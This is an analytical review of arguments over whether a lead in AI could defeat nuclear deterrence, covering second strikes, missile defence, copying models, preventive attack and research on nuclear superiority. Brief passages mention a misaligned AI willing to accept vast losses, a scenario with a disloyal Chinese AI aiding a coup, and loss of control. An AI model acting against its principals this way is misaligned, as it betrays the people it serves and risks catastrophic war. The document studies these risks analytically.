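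## Arguments within AI strategy that arsenals survive or buy time

Pimpale expects a country well ahead in AI to defeat its rivals' countermeasures faster than they can devise new ones. Other writers expect AI to become at least as powerful, but think nuclear weapons would still restrain whoever controlled it, at least for a while. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the fullest version of this view. It concludes that nuclear arsenals mostly buy time, which helps only states with AI of their own.

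### Time to build a better deterrent

The author thinks slow technological progress did a lot to keep the Cold War from becoming a nuclear war, because each side had time to protect its forces against the other's new weapons. With fully developed intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine, the United States would have been strongly tempted to strike first. By Bostrom's count, the two countries got those missiles only four months apart. Superintelligence could create a much larger gap by automating military research.

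Even so, the author has "low credence" that an attacker could defeat a deterrent just by destroying the weapons. An attacker who knew only roughly where the submarines were would have to cover a large area of ocean around each one with nuclear explosions, all at the same moment. China, with about 600 warheads, would run short of warheads sooner than the United States.

Defences alone look no better. The author calculates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, and many times more for a modern missile that accelerates faster. The Trump administration estimates that Golden Dome, its planned national missile defence, will take three years to build, which the author considers optimistic. A rival could use those years to build more warheads or sabotage the project.

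The author finds it more plausible to combine the two, as Shulman, Aschenbrenner and Pimpale do. But the essay gives no percentages for either part, so it is hard to tell how large an AI lead the attacker would need.

The author thinks the outcome depends on the rival, and that the United States would probably fail to overcome China's nuclear deterrent even if it reached AGI first. China could use its own AI to automate its factories, invent new weapons and help its leaders resist manipulation. Its arsenal would only need to be safe enough to leave Washington unsure whether a first strike would work. That uncertainty would give China time to improve its forces, which would prolong the uncertainty, and the cycle would continue until the pace of invention slowed.

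Russia has many more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI. The author expects its economy and armed forces to become obsolete, and perhaps its political system to collapse as the Soviet Union's did, unless a country such as China supplies it with computing power and advanced models. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overcome. They have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them, and some depend heavily on a larger country, as North Korea does on China for coal and food.

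These last two verdicts seem too confident. A nuclear power can lose most of its influence without losing its deterrent. Russia still deters the United States with the arsenal it inherited when the Soviet Union collapsed. A small arsenal isn't always an easy target, either. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, which are the hardest launchers to find.

Some invented numbers illustrate why AI matters so much to the defender. If a country needs a year to field each new protection for its missiles, and the leader needs two years to find a way around it, the country always has a working deterrent. If AI makes the leader four times as fast, each protection lasts only six months, and the country is vulnerable for half of every year. If the country then uses its own AI to field protections twice as fast, it can keep up again, even with AI much worse than the leader's.

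### Lasting indefinitely or lasting through the transition

People who say that deterrence will survive superintelligence may mean that it will last indefinitely, or only through the transition, the years in which the leader is turning better AI into factories and weapons. Fearon's case is closer to the first claim, since he thinks a threatened country will keep finding ways to hide or deliver a bomb. Delaney makes a weaker claim, that neutralizing an arsenal before its owner notices and intervenes would be very difficult, "possibly even for an early ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

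In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that people can tell whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They suggest that speculating about it might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning about the distant future. It applies less to the transition, because the leader would still have to mine materials, build machines and move them within reach of its rival's missiles, and people have some idea how long that kind of work takes.

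A deterrent that lasted only through the transition could still affect what came afterwards. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, a forum post, warns that if second strikes became impossible, or if one country were about to outmatch all the others, there might be no peaceful arrangement that everyone had an interest in keeping. Governments would therefore need to reach an agreement while their arsenals still worked, and a country that expected its deterrent to fail in five years would bargain differently from one that expected it to last indefinitely.

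### Changing how existing forces operate

A country that is behind in AI can quickly move missile trucks out of their garrisons, send more submarines to sea, prepare to launch on warning, or let more commanders order a launch. Goldstein and Salib suggested the last of these, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani stressed dispersal and concealment. China has more room for such changes than most countries because it normally stores its warheads away from their launchers. None of this requires advanced AI, so even Russia or North Korea could do it.

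But quick changes don't alter the weapons. Dispersal helps only until the AI leader can track the trucks and submarines continuously. An attacker can defeat launch on warning by shortening the warning, and Pimpale considers weapons that would arrive in under ten minutes. If a country needs ten minutes to detect an attack, confirm it and transmit an order, its leaders have about 20 minutes to decide when a missile's flight takes half an hour, and no time when it takes ten minutes.

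These changes also make accidents more likely. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that nuclear powers moving towards hair-trigger alert would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Rendall and colleagues add that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. An AI short of superintelligence could miss things that people grasp intuitively, and a more intelligent opponent might manipulate it.

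Automating early could add to the danger. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, expects people to overrate many applications of AI at first, when they are also less likely to look for errors. A frightened government that rushed to automate would probably do so during this period, and it might preserve its deterrent but still cause a nuclear war by mistake.

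### Finding new ways to retaliate

A country could instead build weapons that the leader has not prepared for. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) recommend this for the United States itself. They wrote the paper for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Pruet was later the lead author of OpenAI's paper on undersea sensing.

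Generous and colleagues argue that existing forces change too slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest warhead modifications typically take a decade. If AI sped up science appreciably, an adversary might find new weaknesses faster than the United States could fix them, and some might be impossible to fix. They consider it "a safer bet" to prepare many different means of attack, including some that the United States has already developed but chosen not to deploy. They think constant innovation could "likely always" preserve the ability to do unacceptable damage in return.

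An arsenal with many types of weapon can be much harder to neutralize. Suppose a superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of finding a way to stop any one type. If the chances are independent, it has a 51 percent chance of stopping every type in an arsenal of three, but only an 11 percent chance in an arsenal of ten. A single breakthrough could still defeat many types together. Much better surveillance, for example, might reveal a torpedo, a smuggled bomb and a new missile while their owner was still building them.

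The LessWrong author's options include stealth bombers, an engineered disease, and the smuggled bombs that Fearon suggested. A threat to release a disease might be hard to believe, because the disease could spread back to the country that released it. The owner of a smuggled bomb has to convince the leader that it exists without helping the leader find it.

Generous and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could start a destabilising arms race. The approach would also suit the United States better than a country with few scientists and little AI. But some of the options, such as a bomb hidden in a shipping container, use old technology and could be designed without a superintelligence. This is another reason to think countries without AI could make better use of the time than the LessWrong author expects.

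### Copying the AI before the leader builds its weapons

The country leading in AI might lose its advantage before it had built enough drones or interceptors to use it. In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider notes that the Soviet Union took three years to follow the American hydrogen bomb, and he thinks a country might now need only about three months to copy an AI model. Horowitz, one of his guests, doubts that there will be a single moment when a country "gets" AGI. He expects AI to keep improving, and worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while the Chinese government adopts them faster.

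If copying the leader's AI takes months and building a national missile defence takes three years, the follower will have similar AI long before the defence is ready. In Delaney's version of this argument, China might expect to catch up, especially if it could still steal finished models well into an intelligence explosion, and so see no need to attack. His counterargument is that China has fewer chips, so with the same model it could run fewer copies and do less research.

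In 80,000 Hours' *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that the best openly available models trail the best AI by about four months and expects the gap to widen. Leading companies can use their newest models to build the next ones while restricting access, which makes those models harder to imitate.

Leicht points out that a lead of a few months hardly matters if a new product takes 24 months to come off a production line. It matters more as factories speed up. If automation cut those 24 months to three, a country with a three-month lead would have finished one generation of weapons, and learned from testing it, before its rival started building the same weapons.

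Progress at sea could remain slow even then. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist and Schneider's other guest, notes that poor radio reception makes large groups of underwater drones hard to coordinate. Horowitz agrees, but says a country with AGI would probably ask it to solve this kind of problem.

Leicht focuses mainly on countries that build no frontier AI, which he fears will lose too much economic leverage to refuse American demands for land, resources or military bases. Two of these countries, Britain and France, have nuclear weapons. Their arsenals should still deter an invasion, but would be little help if Washington cut off their access to AI models or computer chips.

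### Acting before it is too late

A threatened state could also attack the leader's AI project while its own arsenal still worked. Horowitz thinks such an attack by China would rest on three questionable assumptions: that AGI is a finish line that brings a sudden jump in capability, that coming second is worthless, and that China would know what to hit and when. A government with even slight doubts might prefer to wait and try to catch up rather than start a war with a nuclear power. He says starting such a war in peacetime, with no crisis under way, would be nearly unprecedented.

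By his standard, a government would have to be almost certain of losing everything, including its nuclear deterrent, to justify an attack. The earlier formula for sabotage, p > c/L, shows when that standard is right. If American domination is again half as bad as nuclear war, and an attack carries a 50 percent chance of nuclear war, then c/L equals one and even complete certainty would not justify attacking.

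Knowing when to act would be difficult. In 1949, American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test, and some senior American officials still doubted the result. As the Modern War Institute essay notes, no similar evidence is likely to reveal a rival's first superintelligence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

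Delaney partly answers both problems. He thinks an intelligence explosion lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice, whereas a faster one might catch it unprepared and a slower one might never give the United States a decisive lead. He also argues that China would not have to announce a precise limit. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, and this uncertainty makes it more careful. China could begin with hacking and minor sabotage to show that it was serious, leaving time to negotiate.

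The most extreme step on Delaney's list is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the United States. The resulting electromagnetic pulse could damage the power grid and electronics across much of the country, without the attacker having to hit hundreds of separate targets. But this would be a nuclear attack, and American submarines could respond.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity, and they expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if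 it believed its deterrent was about to fail.

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when rivals must guess at each other's abilities. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Her view is in tension with the LessWrong essay, in which slow progress lets countries protect their arsenals. Both could be right, since a slow transition would give a country more time to build submarines but also more chances to panic.

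### How much the attacker has to lose

A reader of the LessWrong essay objected that it overlooked societies run by AI. Such a society could restore its losses from backups, as Bostrom had said of digital minds. It might accept losing 99 percent of everything it had if the enemy lost everything, because the remaining 1 percent could rebuild and expand without opposition.

The author replied that how large a lead an attacker needs for a decisive strategic advantage depends on what the attacker values. An attacker that cares mostly about the distant future, rebuilds easily or tolerates risk can act with a smaller lead. A democratic government that cares about its citizens has to be almost certain of winning with almost no losses. The author expects authoritarian governments to accept sacrifices more readily than democracies, and a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with people's, to accept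 them more readily still.

The effect on the military requirements is large. Against an arsenal of 600 warheads, attackers with different tolerances would need to destroy or intercept these shares:

| Warheads the attacker can accept, on average | Share it must stop |
|---|---|
| 0.05 (about a 5 percent chance that any arrives) | 99.99% |
| 3 | 99.5% |
| 60 | 90% |
| 300 | 50% |

An AI with backups, as in the last row, would also have less need to hit every target at once. It could survive the first retaliation and keep hunting for the remaining submarines. The obstacles that Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe therefore protect much better against a cautious president than against such an AI.

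Rebuilding from 1 percent would still take about 6.6 doublings, which is nearly seven years for an economy that doubles every year and about seven months for one that doubles every month. The society would also need enough surviving chip factories and power plants to start from. While it rebuilt, it would be far weaker than any nuclear power that had not fought. The reader's argument depends on there being no such power, which would be a strange assumption for an AI-run United States that had just destroyed Russia while China stayed out of the war.

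Governments with human citizens might move partway in the same direction. The author thinks that once machines do most of the work, a state will no longer need its people to keep its industry running, and leaders who are safe themselves may become more willing to risk everyone else's lives. The author worries less that these leaders would try to win a nuclear war than that they would risk one for smaller gains, such as a bigger share of the Moon's surface.

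## Disarming a rival, being invulnerable and gaining a usable advantage

"Neutralizing nuclear deterrence" can mean that the state leading in AI could disarm its rival, that it could survive retaliation, or that the rival would give in. Two writers who agree about what AI could do to an arsenal may still disagree about whether it would neutralize deterrence, because a government that would accept 60 nuclear explosions on its territory needs far less from AI than one that would accept none.

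| Text | Year | Mechanism | Lead assumed | Stated confidence | What the argument supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2014 | Unknown inventions, such as molecular manufacturing | Six months in his main example | A decisive advantage is probable; no estimate for arsenals | A usable advantage, without showing how to disarm a nuclear state |
| Shulman | 2023–24 | Mass-produced drones and interceptors | One or two years | "Might be" no contest | Disarming, and invulnerability to missiles |
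| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Sensors, drones, interceptors, unknown inventions | A few months to three years | From "plausible" to "no contest" | Claims all three, but mostly argues for disarming |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | 2025 | Tracking, deception, missile defence, unknown inventions | Sole possession of superintelligence | "Could" and "might" | Disarming and invulnerability, with little detail on either |
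| Mitre | 2025 | A cyber weapon | Not stated | "Might" | A usable advantage below the nuclear level |
| Goldstein and Salib | 2025 | Drones, sensors, hacking, better conventional forces | Not stated | Defeat of arsenals is "far from obvious" | A usable advantage in limited wars, even if arsenals survive |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 2025 | A disloyal Chinese AI and a coup | Equal AI, but five times the computing power | No probability for the nuclear steps | A usable advantage |
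| Fearon | 2025 | First strikes, missile shields, brainwashing | Not stated | Sceptical of all but brainwashing | None, unless AI can control the people who decide |
| Delaney | 2025 | Very fast AI progress, or loss of control | More than a week | 70 percent that China will expect to be disempowered | A rival's fear of losing, whether or not AI could disarm it |
| Winter-Levy and Lalwani | 2025–26 | Tracking, hacking, missile defence | Mostly gradual progress | Deterrence "probably" holds | None, except perhaps briefly after a fast takeoff |
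| Pruet and colleagues | 2026 | Undersea sensing, codebreaking | Undersea science ten times as fast from 2030 | An illustration, not a forecast | Part of a disarming capability |
| Pimpale | 2026 | Cheaper satellites, drones and interceptors | A lasting cost advantage, plus two to five years to prepare | No probability; may never be fully reliable | Disarming, and invulnerability to missiles |
| *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | 2026 | Strikes and missile defences combined | Depends on what the attacker will risk | "Low credence" in strikes alone | A usable advantage over rivals without AI |

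Most of the technical detail in these texts is about finding weapons, destroying them or shooting down missiles, and much less is about why a rival would obey afterwards. Two exceptions are *AI 2027*, in which the rival's government falls, and Goldstein and Salib's article, in which the leader in AI could win smaller wars while its rival keeps its arsenal.

Sources that give more detail are not more confident. For example, Pimpale gives far more detail than Aschenbrenner but is much less confident. Delaney gives the only probability in the table, and it concerns what China will expect.

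The leads are also hard to compare. Bostrom counted the months between two projects reaching superintelligence, whereas Pimpale's argument depends on how long one country's costs stay below another's.

### Where the arguments change subject

Several writers infer one kind of power from another. Aschenbrenner infers the ability to win "without taking significant casualties" from the ability to disable nuclear weapons, but such a victory would also require a defence against weapons that do not fly. Hendrycks and Khoja infer the power to "completely dominate" from the ability to undermine deterrence, but a government that has lost its deterrent can still refuse orders.

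Early in his 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says that if AI undermines nuclear deterrence, it could make a state unrivalled in its ability to "threaten, coerce and dominate its adversaries". He later argues against assuming that such dominance would follow, citing the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

### How the claims come apart

Suppose the leader attacks a rival with 600 warheads and destroys 588 of them, or 98 percent. One submarine escapes and fires 12 missiles with one warhead each. The leader has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit, which is roughly what the United States has now, so it can fire three or four at each warhead. The leader has come much closer to disarming a major nuclear power than anyone could today, but if the shots are independent, there is still a 51 percent chance that at least one warhead gets through and it loses a city.

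A perfect missile shield would stop those 12 warheads but not the smuggled bombs that Fearon suggested. If the rival had hidden five bombs in the leader's ports before the shield was ready, and inspectors had a 90 percent chance of finding each one, they would have only a 59 percent chance of finding all five. An engineered pathogen would be even harder to find, because a small sample is enough to grow more.

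The shield would not disarm the rival either. If it covered only the leader's territory, the rival could still threaten the leader's allies and troops abroad.

Suppose the leading state really can destroy every weapon and stop every missile, but nobody has tested the whole system. Its AI gives an attack a 99 percent chance of success. The president thinks there is an 80 percent chance that this estimate is sound. If it is not sound, the president puts the odds of success at 50 percent. The overall chance of success is then about 89 percent. The president decides not to attack, so the state gains nothing from either capability.

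The president's doubt is reasonable, because intelligence agencies can get even basic numbers wrong. McGinnis-Welsh, in *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory*, reports that American estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles were frequently off by as much as 20 percent. If an attacker counted 500 launchers and the rival had 600, destroying every known launcher would still leave 100. Leaders have another reason to wait because, according to Winter-Levy, they know what nuclear war looks like but have much less idea how bad it would be to live with a rival that had won the race to AGI.

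A president who did trust the system might still not achieve the war's aim. If the president destroyed all the rival's nuclear weapons without losing anyone, then ordered the rival to stop AI research, its officials could agree, hide some of their chips and carry on in secret. The president could bomb any laboratory that was found, but could not easily make thousands of engineers tell the truth. The political scientist Robert Jervis noted in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that even a quick and decisive victory might not bring political gains, because a victor needs a lot of cooperation from civilians. Superintelligence could weaken this objection, because a conqueror whose robots ran the factories and whose AI read every message would need less help from the population.

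A leader can also have a usable advantage without being able to disarm a rival or being invulnerable itself. If a spy gave it the positions of four of a rival's six submarines, it could show them to the rival and hint that it had found the rest. The rival might give up a disputed island, even though the leader could not have sunk any of the submarines.

### Does nuclear superiority bring political gains?

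Political scientists have long debated whether the stronger of two nuclear powers gets its way more often. They study ordinary advantages, such as having more warheads, but their work is the best available evidence on whether a military lead makes rivals concede.

Jervis thought that nuclear weapons had changed international politics because neither superpower could win an all-out war. He counted a state as the winner if it ended up better off than if it had made the concessions needed to avoid the war. Britain won the Second World War in this sense, because it came out worse off than it went in but better off than if the Nazis had won. Some American officials had instead judged victory by which side would suffer less or recover faster. Jervis called this approach "remarkably apolitical" because it ignored whether the "winner" would regret having fought.

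His evidence was that both superpowers had been cautious. For example, he saw the end of the Cuban missile crisis as more a compromise than an American victory. He also agreed that something had deterred the United States from trying to liberate Eastern Europe even when it alone had nuclear weapons. Most of his argument assumes mutual vulnerability, so it cannot refute someone who expects superintelligence to end it. American restraint in Eastern Europe is more relevant, because the Soviet Union then had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

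In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) defend a similar position. They distinguish deterrence from compellence, which means forcing a rival to do something or to stop doing it. They argue that a modest force that can survive an attack is enough for deterrence, but that few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over anything less than national survival. A usable advantage usually requires compellence, so a leader that had escaped retaliation would still face the harder task of compelling its rivals.

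By contrast, Matthew Kroenig argues in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) that a country that would suffer less in a nuclear war should win nuclear crises more often. He treats a crisis as a contest in which each side accepts more and more risk of war until one backs down, and the country that would suffer less can accept more risk. In a data set of 52 pairings of states in nuclear crises, he found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win, even after controlling for conventional strength.

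In *Standoffs*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) studied threats rather than crises, examining 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. They counted a threat as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for those without. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 percent. After they adjusted for the stakes and other factors, the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was not statistically significant. Their data therefore suggest that nuclear weapons do not improve a threat's chance of success much, rather than that they reduce it.

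The 16 percent figure matters most here because it covers targets that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the challenger already had much of what a splendid first strike is meant to provide. North Korea still refused to release the crew of the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968, and Iran refused to free the American embassy hostages in 1979, although either country could have agreed without giving up much.

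But a state can still get what it wants by force after a threat fails. Sechser and Fuhrmann count the 1991 ultimatum to Iraq as a failure because Iraq stayed in Kuwait until the coalition drove it out. A state that could disarm its rivals might likewise take what they refused to give. Sechser and Fuhrmann say nuclear threats fail partly because nuclear weapons cannot seize territory or rescue hostages, and because using them would provoke an international backlash. Robot armies could seize territory, and a disarming strike without nuclear weapons would probably cause less outrage. Superintelligence might therefore be more useful for coercion than nuclear weapons have been.

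Each side disputes the other's data. On the blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig (2013) complained that some results from the threat data implied that weaker states were better at coercion. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that about 85 percent of the crises in the database he used contain no coercive threat. For example, the database lists the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union. McGinnis-Welsh reports that a later reanalysis by David Logan, using other measures of nuclear strength, found that superiority had no significant effect on crises.

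*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that the results conflict because nuclear crises do not all work in the same way, so the findings depend on which cases a researcher chooses and how they classify them.

States also choose which crises to enter, which makes the results harder to interpret. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (2023) finds that the link between superiority and victory weakens as the gap between the arsenals grows. It attributes this to vastly weaker states usually giving in before a crisis begins, unless giving in would also threaten their existence. The crises that do occur are therefore those in which the weaker side will take great risks. If the same is true of AI, the leading side might win many small concessions quietly but meet fierce resistance when it demanded surrender.

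In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) think both camps have drawn unwarranted conclusions because most studies do not adequately account for this selection. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), they distinguish threats that grow out of a crisis a state could have avoided from threats that take it by surprise. A sudden leap in AI could produce such a surprise, so ordinary crises may be a poor guide to what a rival would do.

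### Could a large enough lead deliver all three?

A supporter of the strongest claims could reply that all these failures come from imagining too small a lead. The sensors that find submarines might also find bombs in ports, and an AI that could design a disease might also cure one. The same AI might predict how a rival's leaders would respond to each demand. If one underlying ability produces all of this, the leading side should be able to disarm its rival, protect itself and get its way at about the same time.

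The reply is right that disarming a rival, being invulnerable and gaining a usable advantage are connected. Suppose a given lead has an 80 percent chance of delivering each one. The chance of delivering all three is then 51 percent if the outcomes are independent, 80 percent if they always succeed or fail together, and 40 percent if no two ever fail at once. Someone who thinks each outcome is likely therefore still has to say how closely they are linked to estimate the chance of all three.

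The reply also assumes that the leader is far ahead in every field that matters, including slow physical work such as searching millions of shipping containers. It assumes that the rival did not hide weapons abroad or find another way to retaliate while the lead was still small. The leader's government must trust an AI that it may be unable to check. The rival must believe in the leader's power without learning enough to counter it, or the leader must be willing to attack. The leader must also want something it can get through force or fear.

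The assumption about timing looks especially doubtful for a lead of one to three years. Better software would probably arrive before the factories needed to make huge numbers of interceptors, so the leading country might know where most of its rival's weapons were well before it could stop the ones it had missed. All the assumptions might hold with a lead of several decades, but supporters of the claim would then have to show that one country could get that far ahead before its rivals copied its AI or attacked.

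### What a partial advantage is worth

Sceptics also sometimes address a different claim from the one their opponents make. Supporters of damage limitation see value in stopping most of a rival's weapons, so showing that a perfect strike is unlikely does not answer them. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy says that a single escaped submarine would probably deprive the attacker of "any meaningful notion of victory". Preble and Ruiz write that once a country has a secure second strike, extra warheads provide only "the illusion of leverage".

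Charles Glaser, one of Kroenig's critics, reviewed his 2018 book in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25*, by Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues (2019). Glaser agrees that ten warheads do far more damage than one, and that being able to destroy most of a small North Korean force would strengthen Washington's position. But once tens of warheads have hit major cities and transport hubs, he thinks further differences are likely to be "illusory", because the economy and society could collapse anyway. Kroenig replies that millions of people would survive such an attack, and asks why a government would stop trying to save more of them.

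If Glaser is right, cutting the expected number of arriving warheads from 600 to 60 would be worth almost nothing, because the country would be ruined either way, but the same tenfold cut from 30 to three could change what its leaders were willing to risk. Both cuts would help on Kroenig's view, whereas Glaser's implies that AI would matter most against small arsenals, or when it improved a strike and a defence that were already very good.

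Uncertainty about whether a strike would work can also help the leader, because the rival cannot rule out that it would succeed. A government that thought there was a 30 percent chance its missiles would never launch would still not hand over its capital, but it might give up an island that it would otherwise have fought for. The leader gains this advantage only if the rival recognises that it is behind. According to McGinnis-Welsh, Pakistan has boasted that its weapons and command systems were better than India's, although India probably had the larger stockpile.

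A country can gain a usable advantage and still become less safe. Glaser cites an argument by the political scientist Robert Powell that a less vulnerable United States would press harder in crises and could therefore become more likely to suffer a nuclear attack. Suppose a country would lose 20 cities in a nuclear war, and its leaders are willing to run a 1 percent risk of war in each crisis. AI then reduces the likely loss to two cities, and the leaders start accepting a 5 percent risk. The average loss per crisis falls from 0.2 cities to 0.1, but the chance of at least one nuclear war over 20 crises rises from 18 percent to 64 percent.
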